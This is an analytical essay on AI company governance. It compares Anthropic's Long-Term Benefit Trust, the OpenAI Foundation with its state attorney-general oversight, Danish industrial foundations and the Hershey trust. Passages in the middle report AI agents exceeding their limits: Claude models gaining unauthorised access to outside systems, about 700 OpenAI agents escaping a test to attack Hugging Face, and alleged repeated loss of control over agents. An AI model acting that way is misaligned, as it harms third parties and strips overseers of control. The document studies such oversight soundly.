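Anthropic publishes its scaling policy, its Risk Reports with some redactions, and the names of new trustees. The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, so outsiders don't know the trustees' voting rule or the grounds for removing a trustee.

Besides the agreement, the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* asked Anthropic to report whether and when the trust had elected directors, and to promise to announce any change in the trust's powers. Anthropic has reported the elections unevenly, leaving outsiders to guess who had appointed Chris Liddell. Kingston also found it strange that the company's main description of the trust still placed the trust's board majority in the future after Anthropic had announced it.

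Kingston guessed that a stock market listing would force the company to disclose much of this, and the prospectus did explain how the shares and board seats work. Securities rules also require a company that goes public to file its charter, bylaws and important contracts. Those contracts probably include the agreement that gives the trustees information and resources. It is less clear whether they include the trust agreement, which governs one stockholder's internal affairs. If filed, both agreements would appear in the registration statement's list of exhibits.

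As a listed company, Anthropic must now report within four business days when a director joins or leaves. It should also have to describe any arrangement under which somebody else selected a new director, which would prevent a repeat of the confusion over Liddell. If a director resigns because of a disagreement over the company's policies, Anthropic must describe the disagreement. A director chosen by the trust could therefore warn the public about the dangerous model by resigning.

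These rules cover directors and senior executives but don't ordinarily cover the trustees of a stockholder, so a trustee who resigned in protest could disappear from the list as quietly as Cuéllar seems to have done. The trust isn't a charity, so it also doesn't file the annual return that most American charities must publish, which lists trustees and their pay.

The trustees' pay might also become public under the rules for listed companies. A listed company must disclose dealings worth more than $120,000 with anyone who holds over 5% of a class of its voting shares. The trust holds all of Class T, so if Anthropic pays a trustee more than $120,000, it will probably have to disclose the payment.

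### The trust's record so far

If the trustees had persuaded Amodei to postpone a release last spring, he might never have mentioned it, and a chief executive who expects the trustees to object may drop a plan before they hear of it. So a lack of public action does not mean that the trustees have done nothing, but it is also what outsiders would see if the trustees had never raised an objection.

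#### Choosing directors

The clearest evidence of what the trustees were looking for is their choice of directors. They chose Kreps, Hastings, Narasimhan and probably Liddell, all of whom have held senior positions in large companies and none of whom is an AI safety specialist. Narasimhan's experience may be the most relevant, since a drug company has to prove that a product is safe before selling it and often waits years for permission. The trustees seem to have wanted people who could supervise a very large business, and to have assumed that such people would listen to the specialists on the staff.

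The trustees have been slow to fill seats. Kreps announced his own departure, and there is no sign that the trustees have ever removed a director. It is not known whether they have considered doing so.

#### The policy rewrite of February 2026

Under earlier versions of the scaling policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. Calvin's list describes the change as abandoning the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz.

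This event clearly called for the trustees' attention. The earlier policy required the board to consult the trust before approving changes, so the trustees presumably gave an opinion, but nobody has published it. When the new version took effect, the trust had only three members, and Cuéllar had been one of them for 34 days. Liddell had joined the board 11 days earlier. It is also unclear how the directors chosen by the trust voted.

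The trustees did gain rights over Risk Reports in version 3.0 and the revision two months later. They may have accepted a weaker promise in return for a larger part in judging each case. Or Anthropic may have offered these rights to answer its critics, with little involvement from the trustees. Either way, the new rights matter only if the trustees use them, whereas the old promise bound the company even when they were not paying attention.

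#### The intrusions disclosed in July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems without authorisation. It later halted cybersecurity evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic also said it planned to work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review.

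These responses are sensible, but Anthropic's published summary of them does not mention the trust. The trustees may have learned of the incidents in a briefing before the public did. They may also have asked for METR's review, although their formal right to demand one covers only Risk Reports, not incidents. Bernanke had been a trustee for three weeks at the time of the disclosure.

When Amodei replied to Calvin in October, he listed things that Anthropic had done for safety to its own disadvantage, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological information aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. None of these decisions is credited to the trust in Mowshowitz's summary of the list. The trustees might have supported or even proposed some of them, but Amodei was answering the accusation that Anthropic puts its business first, and an example of the trustees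 forcing a hard decision would have helped his case.

#### The listing

The listing weakened the trustees' position, notably by making their fourth board seat depend on a committee's consent. The largest gap in their record is whether they agreed to the changes and what they asked for in return.

The trustees' only known act in the final weeks was to appoint Stubbs on 21 October, five days before the company filed its prospectus publicly. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported the appointment and noted that the trust can appoint most of the board. The prospectus warned investors that the trust's interests might differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Such warnings are routine for any powerful stockholder, so this one is little evidence of how independent the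 trustees are in practice.

Public officials wanted more information before Anthropic's shares went on sale. On 15 October, Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, urged the company to delay the listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. He helps manage pension funds with more than $325 billion in assets, of which only about $7 million was exposed to Anthropic through private equity. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. In November, officials from five states made their own requests for disclosure.

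The Standard noted that Anthropic also declined to comment when Reuters reported on the governance terms in its prospectus. A company about to sell shares has legal reasons to say little outside its filings, so its silence is weak evidence of anything. The listing went ahead five weeks after Levine wrote. He had addressed his letter to Amodei, although it is the trustees' job to ask whether the chief executive is moving too fast.

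## OpenAI's nonprofit parent and the attorneys general

Public officials have more power over OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, than over Anthropic, which Mark Levine could only ask to wait, because a charity controls OpenAI. The charity is a Delaware nonprofit with headquarters in California, and the attorneys general of both states can go to court if its directors neglect its purpose.

### What the board could do in November 2023

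OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 but had no seat on that board. The directors also had no duty to increase investors' profits. When they lost confidence in the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, they could therefore dismiss him without anyone else's approval.

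The board found it harder to keep Altman out than to dismiss him. TIME describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion. Most of the employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board took him back five days after dismissing him. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, left the board.

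No one had legally overruled the board. Microsoft and the staff had no votes, so the directors could have stood by their decision, but they would then have controlled a company with few employees and little hope of new money. They had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but no successor whom the staff would follow. They also had not given an explanation good enough to make people accept a large financial loss, having said little more than that they had lost confidence in him.

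Toner and McCauley later wrote in *The Economist* that self-regulation by AI companies would be unenforceable under the pressure of profit, and that governments must play an active role. Their experience supports this view, but it tested only a board's most drastic power, dismissing the chief executive. Employees who would resign over a dismissal might object but stay if the board delayed a product by six months.

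### How two states kept the charity in control

Altman's dismissal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors added pressure in late 2024 by putting in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. That December, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation should run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that a former OpenAI employee helped to organise, points out that the nonprofit would have had only a minority stockholder's powers.

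Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Humanity is as vague a beneficiary as any in the old English cases, but charity law allows the attorney general to represent it. Jennings hired outside counsel and a financial adviser, and coordinated with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who ran his own investigation.

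In May 2025 OpenAI gave up the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with the states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), so the evidence of their influence does not come only from the two attorneys general, who have an obvious interest in taking credit. They achieved the change without filing a lawsuit, and OpenAI completed the revised restructuring on 28 October 2025.

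### What the attorneys general obtained

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N shares in the company, OpenAI Group PBC. These shares give the Foundation's board the sole right to appoint the company's directors, whereas Anthropic's Class N shares normally have no vote. The Foundation can also remove directors, and the company needs its approval to sell itself, change its mission or issue new stock with the right to vote for directors. OpenAI agreed to these terms in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General's Office, and in return Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring.

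Stockholders other than the Foundation can help remove directors but not choose them. Not For Private Gain explains that a two-thirds vote of the stockholders can dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months. At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). If every share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, the removal would need the votes of about 90% of the remaining stock, so it could not pass without Microsoft's support.

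The Foundation's safety and security committee can require the company to make a model safer or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. If OpenAI had built the model that finds flaws in hospital software, the committee could therefore order the six-month delay itself, and the directors could not lawfully object that it would cost too much, whereas Anthropic's directors must weigh that cost.

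*Not For Private Gain* argues that if the committee allowed the model to be released for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could intervene because the committee's members had breached their duties to the mission. But the attorneys general would have to prove that the reasons were commercial, and the members would presumably say they had thought the model safe enough.

The memorandum also gives Bonta's office regular access to OpenAI. Senior company executives must be available to meet the office every quarter, and Foundation directors twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. Notice is weaker than a veto, since Bonta would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI or a judge to stop the change. In a letter to Bonta that May, OpenAI (2025) had mentioned a dispute over the scope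 of his authority. By signing the memorandum, it accepted that a San Francisco court would settle disputes about the undertakings.

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation has a financial stake in the company. The stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and a warrant will give the Foundation more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could make the Foundation favour speed over caution. If delaying a model's release cut the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose $13 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases, and its directors might persuade themselves that releasing the model was the charitable choice.

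### The committee's first year

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in another Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) report, because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Some evidence has since come from Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. He testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its questions had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging, but could not establish when or why the committee had acted.

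It is much less clear how useful the committee was during the worst incident of the year. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that the test did not have to stop. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

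It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so its remit included the decision to resume testing. But its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The committee has a stronger legal power than Anthropic's trustees, but like them it depends on the company to tell it when to use that power.

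Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, formerly one of Anthropic's trustees, about seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company, lists 11 Foundation directors, all of whom except Christiano and Kolter also serve on the company's board. The Foundation would therefore need votes from a company director's fellow board members to dismiss that director. The memorandum requires directors with both roles to take annual training in their separate duties, which seems a modest remedy for such a large conflict.

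### California's lawsuit

In September 2026, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he later served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued both the Foundation and the company. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that the models were under control. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

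An OpenAI spokesperson said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

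The suit claims that OpenAI violated California's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance. Neither claim requires a charity to control the company, so Bonta could bring similar claims against Anthropic, whose models have also broken into outsiders' systems. The state seeks court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but an order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fine.

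The complaint also raises doubts about OpenAI's 2025 commitments, which entitled Bonta's office to "timely information" about the company's operations. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt with his office constructively. If Bonta is right, regular meetings with an AI company are of limited use once it has something embarrassing to hide, and part-time trustees without subpoena power would do no better.

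### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of its main early donors, sued it in 2024, when he was running a rival AI company. He accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying the charity and sought more than $100 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of the restructuring.

On 18 May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal, and an antitrust claim was unresolved at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026).

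Both sides in the case argued about the states' agreement. Musk's lawyer called it a "hastily arranged deal", which is hard to reconcile with a Delaware review that lasted more than a year. *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition* (Swift, 2025) reported OpenAI's argument that Musk was trying to "usurp" the authority of the attorneys general. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* described the judge as deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials, though she did not dismiss the case for that reason. But if courts defer to agreements made by officials, a bad agreement could protect a charity's directors from anybody who might have enforced the charity's purpose better.

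Musk was a poor substitute for a public enforcer, because a victory would have crippled his competitor. His lawsuit was still useful to the public, because Kolter had to testify at the trial and described the committee's two delays there.

### The Foundation and the trust compared

The table sets the Foundation beside Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

| Question | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
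|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the company's directors? | The Foundation's board appoints all of them | The trustees elect four of seven, one of them only with the nominating committee's consent |
| Who can remove them? | The Foundation, or two-thirds of stockholders within a yearly limit | The trustees can remove three freely and a fourth with consent; other stockholders can remove the rest |
| Who can sue over the purpose? | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | The company, long-term groups of stockholders and a few others with standing |
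| Who can override it? | Nobody can take its Class N shares without its board's consent | Reportedly the founders and employees together |
| What is public? | The states' conditions, but not the contract behind the safety committee's approval right | The charter and prospectus, but not the trust agreement, as of early October 2026 |
| How many of its members sit on the company's board? | Nine of 11 | None |

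The Foundation has more power over its company than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic, but most of the people who would use that power also help run the company. Anthropic's trustees are outsiders who can assess the board's decisions without having made them, though that advantage is worth less if they can't change those decisions in time.

Anthropic's insiders may be able to overrule the trustees, while the OpenAI Foundation would have to consent to any reduction in its power. That consent might not be hard to get, because nine directors sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's. But Bonta would have 21 days to object, and no public official had a similar right when Anthropic's listing made the trustees' fourth seat depend on a committee.

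### Whether OpenAI's crisis could happen at Anthropic

Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, said that it could not. He was right about the trustees, who cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, but a majority of the directors could do so without the trustees' prompting.

The founders could not use their votes to remove the trust's directors after such a dismissal, so Dario Amodei's supporters would have strong reason to try the kind of pressure that worked in 2023. Amodei made a more careful claim than Israel, telling TIME that Anthropic's checks and balances made it "much harder" for such a crisis to happen.

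The trustees' distance from management helps prevent a crisis. They don't work with the chief executive every week, so a personal quarrel is less likely to turn into a dismissal. Having to act through directors also gives them time to explain themselves and look for a successor, which OpenAI's board failed to do.

That delay is a problem if the danger comes from a product rather than a person. Suppose Anthropic plans to release a dangerous model in three weeks. OpenAI's safety committee could halt such a release the same day. Anthropic's trustees would need to find new directors and get the nominating committee's consent for one of them, and the new board would then have to understand the test results before the release date. The trustees could stop the model sooner only if the managers' case for releasing it relied on marginal risk, because the Risk Report would then need the trustees' approval.

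Kolter's testimony suggests that a body can have more direct power without causing a revolt. His committee delayed two models, and OpenAI's staff did not threaten to leave. People who lose an argument about a release date keep their jobs and shares, and they may win the next argument. The trustees' main power, replacing directors, is closer to what OpenAI's board did in 2023, and they may be reluctant to use it because it could cause a similar revolt. The trustees' distance therefore seems to make a crisis less likely partly because it weakens the check they provide.

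### Public officials as enforcers

An attorney general owns no shares in the company and can act for hospital patients who have never heard of its trustees or directors. The office can also demand documents before suing, which most private enforcers cannot. In Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025), Jennings said she would sue if she had to, and Bonta has now sued. The two attorneys general did their most valuable work earlier, when they stopped OpenAI from removing the nonprofit's control, which a court would have found much harder to restore afterwards.

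A lack of resources limits the attorneys general more than a lack of willingness. An attorney general's office supervises many charities and has few people who can tell whether an AI test environment is secure. The Foundation must reimburse California for experts, but only when they review a major change that requires 21 days' notice. The state itself must pay for any month-to-month checks on whether the safety committee is doing its job.

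The state's own finances can create political pressure. California attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. OpenAI's first undertaking in the memorandum is to keep its headquarters in California, which benefits the state but has no obvious benefit for humanity. Bonta still sued OpenAI a year later, but he might have asked for more in 2025 without this financial pressure.

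Pressure can also come from the federal government. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. An elected official may also prefer a conspicuous lawsuit after an attack over the dull supervision that might have prevented it.

The states negotiated with OpenAI in private. When former employees and three Nobel laureates asked them in April 2025 to block the restructuring, Bonta's office would not confirm that it was investigating, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*. In private, a company may admit more and agree to terms that it would fight for years in court. But the critics could not comment on the final terms before the parties signed them. They still can't read the contract that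 defines what the safety committee may approve, so they don't know whether "safety and security" covers, for example, OpenAI's work for the Pentagon.

In 2026 a coalition asked Bonta to reopen his agreement with OpenAI before the company sells shares to the public. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition wanted an independent valuation of the charity's assets and a review of whether the Foundation was independent enough. Bonta can press OpenAI for better terms, but he cannot impose them through the memorandum. A later attorney general and OpenAI could also end the memorandum by mutual written consent, and it does not require them to consult the public first.

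## What other companies controlled by trusts and foundations show

Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation have not controlled AI companies for long. Foundations and trusts have controlled breweries, drug companies and a chocolate maker for much longer, in some cases for more than a century. None of those companies sold anything like a dangerous AI model, but their history shows how people behave when they control a company without owning it and nobody can easily dismiss them.

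### Denmark's industrial foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit body that holds a controlling stake in a business, usually because the founder donated shares to it late in life. Under Danish law, the founder cannot take the shares back. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk.

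The directors of a typical foundation choose their own successors and receive fixed pay. Their average age is 64, so few are hoping for a better job. Anthropic's trustees are in much the same position, except for the override.

*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) used accounts from the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992, and found that foundation-owned companies did slightly better than those with personal owners or dispersed shareholders. Later studies have found roughly equal profitability. The Danish results don't support a standard economic argument that foundation-owned companies will do badly because people who cannot profit from a company's success or lose their posts over its failure have little reason to watch its managers.

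Hansmann and Thomsen give three reasons for caution about that comparison. Foreign buyers often take over the most profitable Danish companies, which then drop out of the figures, while foundations usually refuse to sell. Foundation-owned companies may also earn high average returns because they are short of capital and pursue only their best opportunities. Finally, smaller foundation-owned companies tend to do worse than comparable companies, while larger ones do better.

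### Survival, debt and the problem of selection

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned companies, excluding banks and other financial firms, with about 50,000 other Danish companies a year from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees and the others 38, so the study also compared them separately with large companies and with family-owned ones.

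| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies | Compared with family-owned companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% | 6 points higher after adjustment |
| Companies that closed or merged | 1.5% | 2.8% | No significant difference after adjustment |
| Companies alive at age 30 that were gone by 60 | 30% | 80% | Foundation-owned companies still lasted longer |
| Index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.01 higher after adjustment |

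More equity means less debt, which helps a company survive a bad year. Managers also stayed longer at foundation-owned companies, once the researchers adjusted for the number of managers at each company. But managers were more likely to leave after a financial loss at foundation-owned companies than at family firms. So the foundations' directors seem to have monitored performance, even though nobody could dismiss them for failing to do so.

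The survival figures cover only companies that reached age 30. A founder typically creates a foundation about 30 years after starting the company, so businesses that failed early never had the chance to become foundation-owned, and including them would have favoured foundation ownership. Another bias remains. Founders choose a foundation when they think it suits the company, and it best suits a business with steady cash flow and little debt. Such a company might have lasted just as long under other owners. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that a company's stability could lead to foundation ownership rather than result from it, and they did not test whether long-term behaviour improves performance.

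Hansmann and Thomsen answer a similar objection, that profits at foundation-owned companies come from the founder's talent rather than the ownership structure. The companies in their sample had been under foundations for about four decades on average, which is a long time for a founder's talent to keep raising profits. This is persuasive about talent, which fades, but less so about advantages that can last, such as steady demand for beer.

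Another weakness of the survival measure is that it counts a merger as a failure to survive. Foundations' charters often require them to keep the company, so some of their companies survive because the owner won't sell. The research was also funded by organisations with an interest in the results. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in a correction, *Corrigendum*, that they had grants from nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The funding doesn't make the findings wrong, but independent replication would be welcome.

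### What the Danish evidence says about an AI company

The Danish record is most useful as evidence against the claim that self-selecting trustees with fixed pay are bound to neglect their work. Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 foundation-owned companies to find out why foundation directors do their work well. They scored each foundation on features that keep its directors focused on the company's performance but at some distance from the company's managers. Companies whose foundations scored higher tended to perform better. The researchers favor the explanation that directors come to identify with the founder's role, but they could not rule out a simpler one, that distance keeps managers from winning the directors over.

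Anthropic's trustees might identify with their role just as strongly. But a foundation director who wants the company to prosper can check the accounts every year, while a trustee who wants AI to go well for humanity may get no comparable signal until something has gone badly wrong. The purposes also differ. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which Hansmann and Thomsen call typical, puts continuing and developing the founder's companies first and gives surplus profits to good causes. Releasing the dangerous model could be consistent with that purpose if it made the company more secure.

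Newer research looks at how companies treat outsiders. A study across 28 countries found that foundation-owned firms scored about 8 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings, according to one of its authors in IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*. These ratings are based on things like lower emissions and better reporting, so they would probably not reflect a decision to release an AI model two months too early.

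Of the findings about foundation-owned companies, the financial ones apply least to AI companies. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) points out that a foundation-owned company may be short of capital if it cannot sell shares to the public, and Thomsen and colleagues conclude that the form suits companies that can pay for much of their own expansion. Anthropic avoids this problem because it can sell as much stock as it likes without weakening the trust's vote. But this makes it dependent on investors in a way that a cautious foundation-owned company, such as a Danish brewery, rarely is.

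### The authority that supervises the foundations

Denmark has a public authority for industrial foundations within its business ministry. Foundations must send it audited accounts that disclose any dealings in which a director has a conflict of interest. The authority can also act against excessive pay, though it has seldom done so.

The authority checks whether a foundation obeys its charter and the law. It cannot intervene in business decisions, and it can replace directors only for gross violations, which do not include running a company badly. Private citizens generally cannot sue over mismanagement. If a Danish foundation re-elected directors who had released a dangerous product, the authority could do nothing unless the release broke the charter or the law.

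Even so, this is more supervision than Anthropic's trust receives from any public body. The authority reads the accounts whether or not there is a scandal, which American attorneys general rarely have the staff to do. But this routine supervision is good at catching self-dealing, such as a director selling the company his own warehouse, and bad at judging a safety test. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of evidence from several countries, warns that foundation ownership needs a climate of good governance "that cannot be taken for granted". Denmark has unusually little corruption, which another country would not necessarily achieve by copying its foundations.

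### How a foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's board

According to Asianet Newsable, the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls 77% of the votes at general meetings of Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation used those votes in 2025.

Novo Nordisk's share price had been falling since the middle of 2024. Its controlling foundation asked for more seats on the company's board and a faster change of chief executive, according to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*. Mike Doustdar became chief executive in August 2025. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former Novo Nordisk chief executive, joined the company's board as an observer.

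The boards of Novo Nordisk and its foundation then disagreed about how many directors to replace. According to Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave*, Helge Lund, the company's chair, said his board wanted to add a few people with particular skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". BioSpace said the foundation called for more aggressive change to revive the company. Both positions were defensible, because a company that has lost its lead may need new directors, but a new chief executive in the middle of a restructuring may also need directors who already know the company's situation.

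On 21 October, Lund and six other directors announced that they would leave. According to Fortune (2025), the only five who remained were the head of the company that manages the foundation's investments and four directors elected by employees. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that shareholders had elected Sørensen as chair at a meeting on 14 November, along with a new vice chair and other directors. Sørensen now chaired both boards, and said he would stay for at most three years.

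Lund's board saw that the foundation held the majority and called the meeting itself, so the foundation never had to defeat him in a vote. A controlling owner can often get its way like this, because directors who know they will lose tend to leave first. Anthropic's trustees have a weaker threat, since they can freely replace only three of seven directors. If the trustees are unhappy, the three directors elected by stockholders have no reason to resign.

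The new board was in place 24 days after the announcement, but the foundation had been pressing for change for months and had its own chair ready to take over. Anthropic's trustees would not have those months to prepare if the dangerous model were three weeks from release.

The foundation's reasons are also a poor precedent for a safety trust. It acted because the company was losing ground commercially and needed, in its view, to move faster. Share prices gave it a clear reason to act, and other investors had the same complaint. Trustees who replaced directors to slow a company down would be acting while sales were good and most shareholders were happy.

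Sørensen's two posts also brought the boards closer together, whereas Hansmann and Thomsen associate distance between them with better results. He may be the right person for an emergency. But if the restructuring fails, the foundation will have to judge a plan that its own chair oversaw. OpenAI's overlapping boards create the same difficulty.

### The attempted sale of Hershey

Milton Hershey and his wife, Catherine, created a trust in 1909 to run a school for orphans in Hershey, Pennsylvania. In 1918 he gave the trust most of his fortune, including control of his chocolate company. By 2002 the trust owned about a third of the company's equity and held 77% of the votes.

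That July the trustees announced that they were considering selling control. They said they had a fiduciary duty to diversify, according to Education Week (2002), a sensible concern when more than half of a school's endowment is in one stock. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion. Residents and former pupils objected, and so did the state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor. He feared a devastating loss of jobs and tax revenue, according to Levy's *Attorney general urges judge to block Hershey Foods sale*.

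Fisher asked for an injunction on 23 August, and Judge Warren Morgan granted it on 4 September. Morgan relied on a former chief executive of the company, who testified that a buyer would probably cut jobs and close duplicate plants. Morgan also doubted that Hershey would have wanted the sale, because Hershey had built the school, the town and the factory to support one another. Only four of the 17 trustees still lived near the town. Pennsylvania's rule requiring trustees to diversify did not apply to trusts as old as this one.

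An appeal court upheld the injunction on 18 September. The majority in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002) considered only whether Morgan had apparently reasonable grounds for stopping an irreversible sale until he could hear the full case. Pellegrini dissented, arguing that an attorney general may enforce a charity's terms but may not act as an extra trustee or protect the public at large, and that the deed gave the trustees the power to sell.

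The trustees gave up the sale, so no court decided who was right. They promised Fisher not to sell control in future without the court's approval, according to Just Food. Morgan then ordered them to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any such plan, as Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board* reported.

### Whether stopping the sale helped the school

Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated that blocking the sale cost the trust about $850 million and all shareholders together about $2.7 billion. They used an event study, which compares a stock's movement after news with the movement predicted from the wider market. News of the sale raised Hershey's value by over 25% relative to that prediction, and news of its cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%.

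The trust's share of that loss was about $650,000 for each of the school's 1,300 pupils, so on these figures Fisher protected the town's jobs with money meant for needy children.

Hansmann and Thomsen are not convinced by the study, because it covers one incident at one company and Hershey's stock beat both its industry and the Dow Jones average over the four years around that incident. This performance shows that the company did well under the trust, but not that the trust was wise to keep so much of its money in Hershey, because the trustees could not have known in 2002 how the stock would do.

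A better defence of Morgan's decision is that the school had more money than it could use. In 1999 its managers had told the court that the trust's accumulated income was "more than sufficient" to run the school. Another $850 million might have made little difference to the pupils, at least until the trust expanded the school, whereas factory closures would have hurt the town at once. Milton Hershey cared about the town too, but he set up separate trusts for its residents. The trust that owned the company existed for the school, and the intervention seems to have served local interests more than the school's.

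#### Later disputes over the trust

The attorney general's office did not stay so vigilant. It had made an agreement with the school and its trustee to prevent conflicts of interest, but later agreed to cancel it. The school's alumni association sued to restore the agreement. The majority opinion in *In Re Milton Hershey School* (Pellegrini, 2005) let the association bring its case, which a dissenting judge called "a dangerous expansion of standing" (quoted in the later appeal, on FindLaw). The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2006, which left the power to sue with the official who had agreed to the cancellation rather than with the people who knew the school best.

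When the food company Mondelez bid for Hershey in 2016, the trust was under investigation and losing board members, and the attorney general's office was also in trouble, according to Fortune (2016). That July, the trust agreed to reforms, including term limits for its board members. By then Hershey stock made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments, according to another Fortune (2016) article, so the risk that the trustees had tried to reduce in 2002 had grown.

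#### From chocolate to AI

The Hershey case shows that a court can act in time to be useful. Fisher got his injunction in 12 days, less than the three weeks in the dangerous-model example. But he was asking a judge to weigh a sale against job losses, and that took only one good witness. A judge deciding whether a model could break into hospital systems would need several experts, most of them employed by the company. Anthropic's trust is also not a charity, so no attorney general has the right to supervise it as Fisher could supervise Hershey's.

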